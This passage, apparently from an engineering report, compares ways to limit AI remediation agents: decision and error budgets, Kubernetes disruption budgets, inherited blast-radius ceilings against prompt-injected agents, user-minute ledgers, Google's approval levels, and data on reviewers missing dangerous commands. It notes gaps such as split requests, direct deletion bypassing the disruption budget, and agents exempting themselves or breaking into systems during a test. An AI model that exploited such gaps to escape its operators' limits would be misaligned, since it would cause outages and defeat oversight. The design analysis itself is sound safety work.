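A more basic problem than the arithmetic is that a decision budget ignores how much damage each bad decision does. The table compares this budget with the service's own budget, for an agent allowed 100 bad decisions on the service with a million users.

| Event | Decision budget used | Service's error budget used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent makes a typo in an incident report | 1% | 0% |
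| The agent needlessly restarts one of the 100 servers | 1% | 0.02% |
| The agent changes a setting and takes the whole service down for 43.2 minutes | 1% | 100% |
| The agent restarts all 100 servers to fix a real memory leak | 0% | 2.3% |
| Another team's faulty release cuts off half the users for an hour | 0% | 69% |

If the operator counts the typo as a bad decision, it uses up as much of the agent's decision budget as a global outage does. The agent could cause 100 such outages, totaling three full days of downtime, without exceeding that budget. CASE suggests displaying the budget by type of violation, but its formula gives every type the same weight.

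The decision budget also grows with the number of decisions, and it is unclear what counts as a decision. If reading a log counts, an agent that reads a hundred more logs may be allowed one more bad restart. An operator could prevent this by counting only actions that change a live system, but it would still be unclear how to count an error that spreads. Telukunta and colleagues describe an invented case in which one agent mistakes a harmless login anomaly for a stolen password and records this in a memory that other agents share. The other agents then lock accounts and quarantine devices because of that record. The operator could count this as one bad decision or as thousands.

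The service's budget measures the size of the damage but is a poor guide to how well the agent is performing. In the last row of the table, it falls by 69% although the agent has done nothing. In the fourth row, it falls because the agent did its job properly. A decision budget is a better guide to the agent's competence, but the service's budget better indicates how much more disruption users will tolerate. An operator has reason to watch both, since even a competent agent can use up the little budget a service has left.

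Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, combines several limits in an "autonomy budget" for agents that develop software. It covers money, risk and human attention. Risk includes how much of a service's error budget a failure would use, how far the damage could spread and whether anyone could undo it. The operator should pick the plan with the highest value of:

expected benefit − λ × cost − μ × expected loss from failure − ν × human attention

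The weights λ, μ and ν express how much the organisation cares about each item. Because the sum includes expected loss, a likely outage counts for far more than a typo, which corrects the main fault of the decision budget. Bhati presents this as a proposal for others to test and gives no values for the weights.

It is also useful to count human attention, because restricting an agent creates work for people. Suppose an agent that makes 10,000 decisions a month loses its autonomy, and an engineer spends five minutes checking each decision. The checks would take 833 hours a month, roughly the full-time work of five people. Those people would probably start approving decisions without reading them, so the review would still add delay but provide little protection.

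An operator can avoid some of that work by tightening checks only on the actions that matter most. In *From Craft to Kernel* (2026), each session of an agent's work has a "reliability budget" with limits on computing cost and remaining risk. The supervising software chooses how strictly to check an action based on how critical it is and how much of the budget is left, so low-stakes exploration can continue with light checks.

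### Gates on the service's own budget

Other designs start with the state of the service rather than the agent's record. Devineni, in *Your Agent Acts Without Checking Your Error Budget*, compares agents with engineers who do chaos engineering, which means deliberately breaking parts of a live system to see whether the rest keeps working. Before an experiment, a sensible engineer checks how much error budget is left, whether dependencies are stable and whether colleagues are free to help. An agent usually carries out its plan without making these checks.

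Devineni's remedy is a gate, code that the agent must run before it changes anything. The agent must hand the decision to a person if less than 20% of the error budget remains for the services it could affect. It must also wait if more than three requests are already queuing for human approval, because people would be too busy to correct a mistake. It must hand over, too, if it has recently had to pass more than 15% of its work to humans. These thresholds are defaults, which Devineni tells operators to adjust by first running the gate without enforcing it. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Google also uses the state of the error budget as one input to the risk check on an agent's actions.

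This gate is easy to build, since most operators already measure the budget, but it doesn't account for the size of the action. It would let an agent with 21% of the budget left change a setting that could take down the whole service, but stop an agent with 19% left from restarting a single server, which in the earlier example uses 0.02% of the budget. To treat these two actions sensibly, the gate would need an estimate of how much of the budget each would use.

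### Evidence from an autoscaler

The best evidence that a machine can adjust its behavior to the remaining error budget comes from an autoscaler, a much simpler system than an agent. An autoscaler adds copies of a program when traffic rises and removes them when it falls. With too few copies the service becomes slow, and with too many the operator pays for idle computers. *BACC* (Liu, Farkiani and colleagues, 2026) presents an autoscaler that adjusts how much risk it takes based on how much of the error budget is left.

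BACC forecasts traffic several minutes ahead and adds a safety margin large enough to cover a chosen share of its recent forecast errors. If it accepts a 5% risk, for example, traffic should exceed its plan about one time in 20, as long as future errors resemble past ones. BACC accepts more risk and runs fewer copies when much of the budget remains, and does the opposite when little remains.

Liu and colleagues simulated BACC on five records of real traffic, with two measures of service quality and two targets for each. BACC met the target in all 20 combinations. The standard autoscaler in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running services, met it in 16. A fixed safety margin also met the targets, but it left 42% to 100% of the budget unused. BACC needed up to 35% fewer copies.

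Liu and colleagues also ran both autoscalers on real Kubernetes clusters, with a budget of 5%. On steady traffic, the standard autoscaler used only 1.94%, and BACC stayed within the budget with 16.7% fewer copies. On traffic with sudden bursts, the standard autoscaler reached 9.72% and exceeded the budget in all three runs, while BACC never exceeded it. In one run, a burst arrived near the end of the day, when the budget was almost gone, and BACC added copies in time to avoid going over.

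These results support the idea that a fixed level of caution is wasteful at some times and dangerous at others, but they apply only partly to a remediation agent. An autoscaler adjusts a single number and nearly always has a safe option, which is paying for more copies. An agent deciding whether to restart a database has no comparably safe option, because doing nothing may prolong an outage and restarting may start a worse one.

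The autoscaler also became more active as its budget ran out, because adding capacity was the cautious choice, whereas under Devineni's gate the cautious choice is to do nothing without permission.

### Repairing a service that has no budget left

The main objection to budget-based freedom is that it would stop a remediation agent just when its operator needs it. Suppose a service has half its monthly budget left when it goes down completely. After 13 minutes, less than 20% remains, and under Devineni's gate the agent can no longer act alone. From then on, each minute spent waiting for an engineer uses up another million user-minutes, or 2.3% of the monthly budget. The gate explicitly covers remediation and has no exemption for urgent fixes. During a large outage, the agent's request may well have to wait behind several others.

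Moving the threshold would not fix this problem. Outages use up the budget, so a repair agent would have the most freedom when nothing was broken and would lose it as outages got worse.

The human policies avoid this because they never stop urgent repairs. Thurgood exempts P0 fixes, and a total outage would surely qualify as a P0. Tipton and Bramley describe another invented case, in which a fault slowly exhausts the 30-day budget. The engineers stop ordinary releases, but the developers still ship a weekly patch containing only attempted fixes. The freeze holds back optional changes, which carry a risk that users do not have to bear this month.

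Microsoft's *Reliability Starter Kit*, a demonstration for its Azure cloud, applies the same separation to agents. It deliberately makes a third of checkouts fail in a small online shop. An alert fires within two or three minutes, and a minute or two later an agent opens an incident, investigates and proposes a repair. The error budget decides whether developers may release new features, but it does not restrict the agent's investigation. The agent needs a person's approval for every repair, however much budget is left.

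The objection therefore holds only against a gate that freezes every action. An operator could still tie an agent's freedom to the budget by holding back upgrades, tuning and cost-saving changes when the budget is low, while allowing urgent repairs. CASE avoids part of the problem in a different way, because an outage the agent did not cause uses none of its decision budget.

An exemption for urgent repairs needs someone to decide what is urgent. If the agent decides, it can exempt itself whenever the limit applies. A burn-rate alert is more independent of the agent's judgment, and at a threshold of 14.4 it would lift the limit within a minute of the start of a total outage. But an agent that caused the outage with a failed repair would set off the same alert, and so would be free to attempt another repair.

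An operator could use the agent's own record to limit the exemption, granting it only to agents with decision budget to spare and withdrawing it from any agent that had changed the service shortly before the alert. The circuit breaker in Microsoft's draft is similar. By default, it cuts an agent off after five failures in a row, and a person has to let the agent back in. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* treats running out of budget as a point at which an agent must stop, hand over or roll back. Stopping halfway through an update could leave the servers running two versions of the software, so the operator has to decide in advance which of the three applies.

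Even a well-designed exemption only determines whether the agent may act. It doesn't limit how much disruption the repair may cause, and the right fix can prolong an outage, as it did at Google in June 2025.

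## The case for charging each action to an allowance before it runs

A gate that checks only the remaining error budget treats large and small actions alike. Some engineers therefore want software outside the agent to estimate how much disruption each disruptive action will cause before it runs, and to subtract that estimate from a shared allowance. The agent may not go ahead if the estimate exceeds what is left of the allowance or a fixed limit for a single action.

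Operators already use a simple version of this in Kubernetes, the system on which Liu and colleagues tested their autoscaler.

### How Kubernetes refuses an eviction

Kubernetes runs a service as several identical copies, or replicas, spread over many machines. An administrator who wants to repair a machine first removes the replicas on it, and Kubernetes starts replacements elsewhere. Clearing several machines at once could leave the service with too few replicas, so its owner can set a disruption budget. The Kubernetes documentation page *Disruptions* defines this as a limit on how many replicas may be down at once because of voluntary disruptions, such as maintenance.

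Suppose a website has ten replicas and its owner wants to keep at least 90% of them running, a setting that Kubernetes' *Specifying a Disruption Budget for your Application* suggests for such services. Kubernetes keeps count of how many replicas it could remove right now:

disruptions allowed = healthy replicas − required replicas = 10 − 9 = 1

To remove a replica, a maintenance tool sends an eviction request, and Kubernetes checks the count before granting it. Kubernetes' *API-initiated Eviction* lists three possible responses. Code 200 means that Kubernetes has accepted the request and will remove the replica. Code 429 usually means that the budget does not currently allow the eviction, so the tool may try again later. Code 500 means that there is a configuration error, such as two budgets for the same replica.

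With all ten replicas healthy, the first request succeeds and the count falls to zero. A second request gets a 429, even if it comes from a different tool. Once a replacement is healthy, the count returns to one and the second request can succeed if retried. Kubernetes checks and lowers the count in one indivisible step, as the engineering blog ahmet.im explains, so two requests that arrive together cannot both succeed. If a gate only reads the remaining budget, two agents could both read 21% and go ahead.

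Accidents lower the same count. If a machine failure leaves only nine of the ten replicas healthy, Kubernetes blocks all evictions until it has replaced the tenth. Maintenance has to wait even though it did not cause the loss, much as developers under Thurgood's policy stop releasing features after another team's outage.

### What a disruption budget leaves out

A disruption budget counts replicas, but the number of users each replica serves varies. Kubernetes allows one eviction whether a replica serves 100,000 people at noon or 10,000 at night, so its budget, like a limit in minutes of downtime, doesn't account for how many users are affected.

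The disruption budget also limits only how many replicas are down at once. Suppose the website has a million users all day, and those on an evicted replica lose service for the minute it takes to start a replacement. If an agent evicted one replica after another all day, a tenth of users would be cut off at any moment, and Kubernetes would accept every request. The day's disruption would total 100,000 × 1,440 = 144 million user-minutes, more than three times the monthly error budget of 43.2 million.

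Rounding can weaken the limit further. If an owner caps the percentage of replicas that can be unavailable, Kubernetes rounds the resulting number of replicas up, so a 30% limit on a service with a single replica allows a total outage.

Many disruptions never go through the check. A replica can crash while Kubernetes is replacing another, which leaves eight when the budget requires nine. When developers update a service, Kubernetes deletes the old replicas directly and follows a separate limit. In ahmet.im's comparison of eight ways to terminate a replica, only eviction requests fully respect the disruption budget.

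Direct deletion matters most for agents. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* lists commands that AI agents can call, including one that works much like an administrator's ordinary delete command. An agent that used it to restart a faulty replica would bypass the disruption budget. A limit holds only if the operator puts the check in front of every tool the agent can use.

People bypass the budget too. Kubernetes' *KEP-4563* (2024), a proposal for a better eviction process, reports that some administrators ignore disruption budgets, which can cause needless disruption or data loss. They often have a reason, such as a budget that blocks maintenance. If a service has only one replica and its budget requires one to stay available, nobody can evict that replica, so maintenance on its machine never finishes.

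A budget can also block a repair when replicas are broken. By default, when a service has fewer healthy replicas than its budget requires, Kubernetes blocks the eviction of even the unhealthy ones. Owners can change this setting so that Kubernetes always allows unhealthy replicas to be evicted.

### A record that every agent draws on

A count of healthy replicas does not reflect strain elsewhere in the system. Sayali Patil, an engineer who built automation systems at Cisco and Splunk, describes the danger in a May 2026 article for VentureBeat. An agent notices a slow service and restarts it, which is reasonable given what the agent can see. But three other services are handling peak traffic, a shared pool of connections is 87% full, and a database is rebuilding an index. When the service comes back, a rush of requests hits it, and the problem spreads to other services.

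Patil's remedy is a "resilience budget", a constantly updated estimate of how much more stress a system can take before it misses its objectives. It draws on four live signals:

- The burn rate of the error budget. At five times the expected rate, Patil treats the resilience budget as nearly empty, however idle the processors are.
- The trend in the response time that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed. A service that has been slowing down for 40 minutes is in a different position from one that has been steady at the same speed.
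- How full the shared dependencies are. Patil considers this the signal that teams most often miss.
- How users behave, for example how many complete a session or a purchase. This tends to change before measurements of the infrastructure do.

Patil wants each action to use up part of the budget before it runs, rather than have agents only check these signals. Suppose 30% of the budget is left and two agents each plan a restart that would use 20%. If they only check, both find enough left, and together they use 40%. If the software deducts the first restart before it begins, the second agent finds 10% left and has to wait or call a person. The signals alone could not prevent the overrun, because burn rates and response times rise only after a restart has started to cause harm.

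The deduction works only if everyone uses the same record. An agent that acts outside it makes the balance wrong for everyone else. Chaos experiments also add stress, and two teams whose experiments overlap on one dependency can together cause more damage than either planned for. Patil also recommends that operators review each action afterwards as they would an experiment, and use the damage it caused to inform the next decision.

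Patil developed the model through research with engineers at organisations including Intuit, but the article gives no formula for combining the signals, no unit and no test results. The limit on burn rate also seems too strict for a repair agent, because it would stop the agent from acting on its own at a burn rate of five, when Google would not yet page an engineer.

An operator could avoid this by using the other signals to decide how many user-minutes to charge for an action. The operator might charge 10,000 user-minutes for a restart when the connection pool is half full, and a million for the same restart when the pool is 87% full.

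### A ceiling that sub-agents inherit

A shared record also needs rules for delegation. An agent may hand parts of a task to sub-agents, which may delegate further, and the operator does not want each one to start with a fresh allowance. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a ceiling that all of them inherit. The design is mainly a defence against attackers who take over agents by hiding instructions in the data the agents read.

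Each resource, such as a document or a database, has a blast score between 0 and 1. With the default weights, it is:

blast score = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

Scope reflects how many people or systems depend on the resource, and sensitivity reflects how confidential its data is. In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40 and a live company database 0.88.

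The operator sets a ceiling on the total for each session of work. The agent may use any resource for which it has permission and for which:

blast score ≤ ceiling − amount already consumed

The software updates the consumed amount before each action runs. Suppose the ceiling is 1. At first, the agent could change the live database. Editing the team document consumes 0.40, and the remaining 0.60 is too little to change the database. If the agent then delegates, the sub-agent's ceiling is by default 70% of its parent's, or 0.70, and the 0.40 already consumed counts against it. The sub-agent has 0.30 left, enough for two calendar entries but not for another team document edit.

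Muruaga proves that the blast radius never grows as agents delegate, meaning that a sub-agent can reach only resources its parent could also reach. A sub-agent has no permissions that its parent lacks, its ceiling is no higher, and its consumed amount is no lower. Its remaining budget is therefore no larger than its parent's, and any resource that fits within the sub-agent's budget also fits within the parent's. The same argument applies at every hand-over in a chain of any length. An attacker who takes over the fifth agent in a chain can reach only what that agent could.

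The proof assumes that all agents in the chain use the same scores, and that software outside the agents narrows permissions and passes on the full consumed amount at every hand-over. It also assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with this software. The proof does not include the 70% rule, and without that rule the blast radius might stay the same all the way down the chain.

The theorem compares each agent with its parent, so it does not limit the total damage from agents that work side by side. If the first agent created ten sub-agents, each with 0.30 left, they could together consume 3.0, three times the original ceiling, without any of them exceeding its parent's reach. To prevent that, all ten would have to draw on one balance, as in Patil's model.

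Blast scores are also a poor substitute for user-minutes. Each score is assigned to a resource and doesn't depend on how long an outage lasts, so taking a database down for one minute uses as much of the ceiling as taking it down for an hour. Muruaga tested the rules in 99 delegation scenarios, all with the expected result, and a check typically took well under a millisecond. These results are good evidence that the program follows its rules and is fast enough to use, but not that the scores match real damage. Muruaga presents no data from live deployments.

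### From estimate to settlement

An operator could combine these ideas into one procedure that charges agents in user-minutes:

1. Software outside the agent estimates how many users the action will affect and for how long, including the users of dependent services.
2. It compares the estimate with the per-action allowance and with the balance in a shared ledger. If the estimate exceeds either, the agent must change its plan, wait or ask a person.
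3. It reserves the estimated amount by subtracting it from the balance.
4. The agent acts, and an automatic stop ends the action if the disruption reaches the reserved amount.
5. The monitoring system measures how many user-minutes the action really cost.
6. The software settles the account by returning what the agent did not use or charging it for the excess.

On the service with one million users, the monthly budget is 43.2 million user-minutes. Suppose the operator sets the allowance at 2% of that, or 864,000 user-minutes, and the agent proposes a restart that should affect 5% of users for 20 minutes. The estimate is 50,000 × 20 = 1 million user-minutes, which is 136,000 over the allowance, so the software refuses the restart. It would refuse even on the first day of the month, with the whole budget left, whereas a gate based on the remaining budget would allow the restart then.

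The agent can return with a smaller plan. If it can finish in 17 minutes, the cost falls to 850,000. If it first moves most of the users to other servers, the cost may fall close to zero. (It could also split the restart into two requests for 500,000 each, a loophole that the ledger has to close.)

The 2% figure is a convention, like Brown's 25% line for risks, but Google also pages an engineer when a service loses 2% of its error budget in an hour. Ten such actions together use slightly more than 20% of the budget, the level at which Thurgood's rule requires a postmortem for a single incident.

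When little of the budget is left, the balance can be a tighter limit than the allowance. Suppose 2 million user-minutes remain and three agents each have an action to run. Agent B is the one whose restart now takes 17 minutes.

| Event | Change in user-minutes | Balance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A reserves 600,000 | −600,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Agent B reserves 850,000 for its restart | −850,000 | 550,000 |
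| Agent C asks for 600,000, and the software refuses | 0 | 550,000 |
| A finishes, having used 350,000 | +250,000 | 800,000 |
| C asks again and reserves 600,000 | −600,000 | 200,000 |
| B's restart overruns by a minute | −50,000 | 150,000 |

C's request was within the allowance both times, but the balance covered it only after A returned its unused user-minutes. The monitoring system will record A's 350,000 user-minutes as bad service, so the software has to cancel A's reservation when it settles the account to avoid counting the same disruption twice.

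B's overrun shows a weakness of automatic stops. The stop triggered at 850,000 user-minutes, but restoring service to 50,000 people took another minute, so B ended at 900,000, over the allowance. The operator could prevent this by triggering the stop at 814,000. No trigger would be early enough for an action that takes down the whole service, because a total outage uses up the allowance in 52 seconds, less than the minute needed to restore service.

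### Refunds and the cost of waiting

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, proposes a similar procedure for agents that change databases, issue refunds or book flights. The agent has no direct access to these systems. Software first prices an action and reserves the amount, then issues a signed token valid only for that action. If the data behind the price have changed by the time the agent acts, the token is void and the software must price the action again or take a safer course.

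Chen does not return unused reserves. The reserves are set so that, with a chosen probability, total losses never exceed the total reserved. Suppose the operator wants 95% confidence over 100 actions. The simplest method divides the 5% risk equally among them, so each reserve must cover its own action's loss with a probability of 99.95%. Most actions will then cause losses much smaller than their reserves. If the ledger counts user-minutes, agents could use up the month's budget in reserves while users lost very little.

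Refunds avoid that problem, but the software must first confirm that the disruption is over, because another agent may use the refunded allowance immediately. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) refunds the charges for cancelled actions to a ledger that many agents share, but only in simulation.

Chen's way of setting charges also helps with urgent repairs. The charge for an action is the extra loss it would cause compared with a fixed safe alternative, such as passing the request to a person. Suppose the 50,000 users the refused restart would affect have already lost service. Unless an engineer could restore it within 20 minutes, the restart adds no disruption, so its charge is zero and the agent may go ahead. Charging the full million user-minutes would block the restart and leave those users waiting.

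This exemption is better than one based on an alarm because it depends on how much harm the particular repair would add. Restarting healthy servers during the same outage would still count against the agent's allowance. But the software now has to estimate what would happen with and without the action.

### Which steps operators already use

Kubernetes already compares each request with a limit and reserves a place for it, although it counts replicas rather than user-minutes. Automatic stops are also in use, mostly in chaos engineering. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes ChAP, a Netflix system that makes one component fail for a small sample of viewers and checks whether they can still start videos. ChAP ends the experiment early if it harms customers too much.

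ChAP experiments running at the same time share a limit of 5% of the traffic in any of Netflix's three regions. This is close to the common record that Patil wants, but like a Kubernetes budget, it limits how much disruption happens at once. ChAP also runs experiments only in office hours, when engineers are around to help, and never while Netflix is moving traffic out of a troubled region.

Netflix's usual monitoring data were typically five minutes old, and Basiri and colleagues needed a more reliable source of fresh data to make the automatic stop useful. Five minutes of total outage on the service with a million users would amount to 5 million user-minutes, almost six times the allowance. ChAP therefore receives a separate count of successful and failed video starts every second.

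Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers its customers a similar service for chaos experiments. The customer chooses an alarm, for example on response time, and AWS stops the experiment when the alarm goes off. In September 2024, AWS added a "safety lever", which stops all of a customer's experiments in a region and prevents new ones from starting (AWS, 2024).

An experiment is easier to stop than a repair. ChAP and AWS can remove the fault they introduced, and the system should then recover. But if an agent stops a repair just after shutting down a database, users have no service until the database is running again.

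Operators also measure how much of a service's error budget is gone, though they may not know which action used it. Estimating how many user-minutes an action will lose, reserving that amount from the error budget, and replacing the estimate with the actual loss afterwards all remain proposals. Chen has tested estimating and reserving on a real database, using changes proposed by three AI models. With a low budget, the software prevented all losses, but it can do so by refusing most of the risky changes. A repair agent refused that often would leave outages running, and Chen did not test a service that was already failing.

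## The case for fixed limits and human approval

A ledger works only if the software can estimate how much harm an action will do, and an estimate that is too low can let a harmful action through. Some engineers prefer safeguards that depend less on such estimates. They restrict what an agent's tools can do, require a person's approval for risky changes, and treat the error budget as background information. Google, where the error budget originated, runs its own remediation agent this way.

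### What limits Google's agent

Before AI Operator changes anything, separate software assesses the risk of making that change at that moment. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, it considers the state of the error budget, active incidents, software releases in progress and the time of day. A nearly empty budget can raise the assessed risk of an action, but Google doesn't specify the budget level at which the agent may no longer act on its own, or what share of the budget one action may use.

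Google builds firm limits into its tools. No tool may be able to take down production, the live systems that customers use, by itself, whoever is using it. An agent can't run a script directly on the servers and must instead send a request to Actus, a separate program that checks proposed changes and carries them out. Google's safeguards check that there is enough spare capacity and enforce a global rate limit, with the same rules for agents and engineers. Tools that agents use must also support a dry run, which predicts the effects of a change without making it.

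Google also gives each agent its own identity and only the access it needs at the time. If an agent used an engineer's standing access, one bad instruction could bring down systems worldwide.

### A traffic drain from alert to emergency stop

Suppose the example service runs on ten groups of machines, called cells. At peak, each cell serves 100,000 of the million users and could serve 120,000. One cell starts returning errors. AI Operator receives the alert, concludes that the machines are faulty and proposes to drain the cell, which would send its users to the other nine.

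Actus turns the proposal into an exact plan and does a dry run. It confirms that the plan addresses an open incident, checks for conflicting actions already in progress, and then checks capacity. With one cell drained, the other nine would each serve about 111,000 users, which they can handle. If an engineer had already drained another cell for maintenance, the remaining eight would each have to serve 125,000, and the plan would fail the capacity check however much error budget was left.

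At 3 a.m., when only 100,000 people are using the service, a single cell could serve everyone, so the capacity check alone would allow the agent to drain nine of the ten cells. The rate limit is meant to stop a mistaken agent from draining them in quick succession.

Even when a plan passes these checks, Actus sends it to an engineer for approval instead of running it autonomously if the risk score is high or production is behaving abnormally.

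After the drain, Actus keeps checking whether it succeeded, and AI Operator waits to see whether the alert clears. Engineers can step in at any point with Google's "Red Button", which can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw every agent's permission to act alone.

Google doesn't publish the rate limits, the risk threshold or how often Actus overrules an agent. Google's account is good evidence of how a careful operator builds such a system, but it doesn't show how many outages the safeguards have prevented.

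### Who approves what

Google describes an agent's freedom in five levels:

| Level | Who investigates | Who approves the repair | Who carries it out | Google's use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer | Manual work |
| L1 | AI | Engineer | Engineer | Tools that suggest causes |
| L2 | AI | Engineer | AI | AI Operator, critical operations |
| L3 | AI | AI | AI | AI Operator, minor incidents |
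| L4 | AI | AI | AI, over many steps and in unfamiliar incidents | A later stage |

Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not define "minor" or "critical". They also treat L2 partly as a temporary stage, in which engineers learn to trust the safeguards. An agent moves up to L3 only for specific, well-understood situations, after its proposals have matched repairs verified by human experts. The match must be exact. If the right repair was to roll back a particular program to a particular version, an agent that proposes a rollback without specifying both gets no credit.

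This is a demanding test of accuracy, though Google doesn't publish the agent's score. It measures how often the agent is right but doesn't account for how much damage its mistakes do. An error rate of one in a hundred is tolerable if a mistake restarts one server, but much less so if it changes a worldwide setting.

Google's figures for L1 suggest that operators can mitigate incidents much faster without letting an agent act. In a controlled comparison, showing engineers an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause reduced the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. Google credits a second tool, which assembles the relevant evidence on one screen, with cutting that time by roughly 44% in the incidents it supports. There is no equivalent figure for AI Operator, so it isn't clear how much more time Google saves by letting the agent make the repair too.

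### When repairs make an incident worse

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026), who co-wrote the paper on Netflix's ChAP, gives a reason to keep people involved even if agents usually succeed. Hochstein was responding to Boris Tane, who founded a company on the idea that agents should answer every alert first and page a person only when they meet something new.

Hochstein sees putting agents on call as automating a control system, since operations work consists of actions that keep a system healthy. The more states a controller has to handle, the more complex it must be (Ashby's law). An AI agent is complex enough that it might manage a job too varied for simpler automation. But a complex controller is hard for people to understand when it fails. Hochstein cites the crashes of Air France flight 447 and two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft as examples.

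Hochstein expects agents to fix many incidents. The dangerous incidents are the ones they try to fix but can't. Each failed repair changes the system further, and a person joins only after several repairs have failed. That person has to understand both the original fault, which was too hard for the agents, and every change they made. The agents may still be trying new repairs, so the engineers could be working against them.

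Hochstein thinks better models might not help, because their behavior may become harder to predict. Hochstein's example is OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. They pursued their goal in ways that would seem unreasonable in a human colleague. However, those agents were taking a cybersecurity test rather than repairing anything, and the incident Hochstein describes is a prediction.

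This is plausible because AI Operator already investigates again and looks for another repair when the first doesn't work. Google requires circuit breakers to prevent runaway loops but doesn't specify how many attempts an agent gets. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, has a circuit breaker that hands the incident to a person after repeated failed repairs of the same object, repeated refusals by the safety policy, or a change that fails to improve the signal that prompted it. Under that last rule, the engineer would take over after one unsuccessful change instead of ten.

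### Agents that may investigate but not repair

The team behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, avoids most of this danger by letting its agent diagnose incidents but not repair them. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because responses from an AI model were stalling. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent had posted a diagnosis with supporting evidence and a recommended next step. The engineer on call read it and replied with one sentence.

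An agent can do this work with very little power, since 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. Unsupervised sessions are read-only by default, and requesting administrator access in one returns an error. Only people may close a ticket or change its severity, so the agent can't mistakenly declare an incident over. The agent increasingly drafts fixes too, but an engineer must review each one.

LegalZoom, an online legal-services company, doesn't let its agent see the tools that change data. The agent sees only a tool for proposing a change. If a person approves the proposal in Slack, a messaging program, other software makes the change. Instructions in a prompt can't guarantee that a person approves every change, because a model with a tool for changing data can use it regardless of its instructions.

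*Containing the Autonomous Operator* sets permissions by environment. An agent may read data anywhere and change most things in a development system, where mistakes do not reach customers. Changes in production need approval, and the agent may never delete anything there. Each approval covers one exact command and expires, so the agent can't use it later for something else.

None of these rules depends on how much error budget is left. They would stop an agent from deleting a production database on the first day of the month, when a budget would be most permissive. They also work when nobody can say how many user-minutes would be lost to the deletion.

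### Does an allowance invite spending?

Supporters of fixed limits can also object that a budget encourages teams to use it up. Google's engineers treat unused error budget as a missed opportunity. Treynor Sloss writes in Google's *Introduction* that developers would ideally spend all of it taking risks to launch features quickly. Google's *Embracing Risk* recommends exceeding an availability target only slightly, and describes the target as "both a minimum and a maximum".

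Chubby's outages show how far Google took this idea. Chubby is a lock service, which programs on different machines use to coordinate, for example to agree on which of them may change a file. Its global version had copies in several regions and failed so rarely that other teams built services that could not work without it. When it failed, those services failed too, often in ways users noticed.

Google responded by deliberately taking down the global Chubby service in any quarter when real failures had not already lowered its availability to the target. The planned outages exposed unsafe dependencies on Chubby soon after teams added them.

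If an operator gives an agent an allowance in the same spirit, the agent may treat it as disruption it is entitled to cause. In the earlier example, an agent with an allowance of 864,000 user-minutes could restart some servers and cause 850,000 user-minutes of disruption, or first move most of the users elsewhere and cause almost none. The first plan is quicker, and because both are within the allowance, the limit gives the agent no reason to choose the second.

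As the error budget runs low, developers ask for more testing themselves, because an outage could delay their next launch. An agent lacks this reason to conserve the budget because it has no launch of its own to protect.

Chubby is weaker support for this objection than it first appears. Google took the service down to find dangerous dependencies, at a time it chose, and not merely because some budget was left over. Google also wrote this advice for people, in a 2016 book. (It announced a new edition in October 2026 (Beyer and Huska, 2026, *SRE book second edition*).) Experiments would have to show whether agents treat an allowance as an entitlement, and the answer may depend on what the operator rewards them for.

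An operator can also answer the objection by keeping the allowance as a limit on disruption and adding a second test of whether an action is worth any disruption at all. Actus has a simple version of this test, which confirms that an action targets an open incident. That would stop an agent from restarting healthy servers for no reason, but it would accept almost any restart while an incident was open.

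A stronger test compares the disruption a repair is expected to prevent with the disruption it is expected to cause. Suppose a fault has cut off 10,000 people and would last another 30 minutes. Fixing it can save at most 300,000 user-minutes. If the repair would interrupt 50,000 other users for 17 minutes, it would cause 850,000 user-minutes of disruption, almost three times as much as it could prevent. The repair would be within the allowance but fail the stronger test. If the agent first moved those users and reduced the disruption from the repair to 50,000 user-minutes, the repair would pass both tests.

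The software should also compare the available plans, or an agent could still choose a repair with high costs and only slightly higher benefits. Bhati's proposed formula would do this by selecting the plan with the highest expected value after subtracting its costs. The entitlement objection therefore applies to an allowance used alone, and is much less of a problem when plans must first pass a test of value.

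### Waiting for an engineer

Human approval takes time, and users may be without service while they wait. Google's *Introduction* states that "humans add latency." A system that can avoid emergencies that need human help may be available more of the time, even if it fails more often.

Suppose an agent has the right repair ready and an engineer needs five minutes to wake up, read the proposal and approve it. If the fault affects 5% of the million users, the wait adds 250,000 user-minutes of harm and uses 0.6% of the monthly error budget. In a total outage, the same wait adds 5 million user-minutes and uses almost 12%. Waiting for approval therefore does the most harm in the largest outages, when operators are also most reluctant to let an agent act alone.

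The engineer also has to notice when a proposal is wrong. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day for approval with one that sends 500. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", and may approve a dangerous one too.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has the most direct data on this problem. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably safe, so Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

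An automatic classifier, a program that decides whether to block each command, caught 89% of the same dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that it had allowed. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would therefore have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

The testers were not on-call engineers, and they worked in a test environment, where they had less at stake than on their own systems. Anthropic also sells the product whose classifier performed so well, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. But the results make it hard to assume that people will notice a bad repair just because they are asked to approve it.

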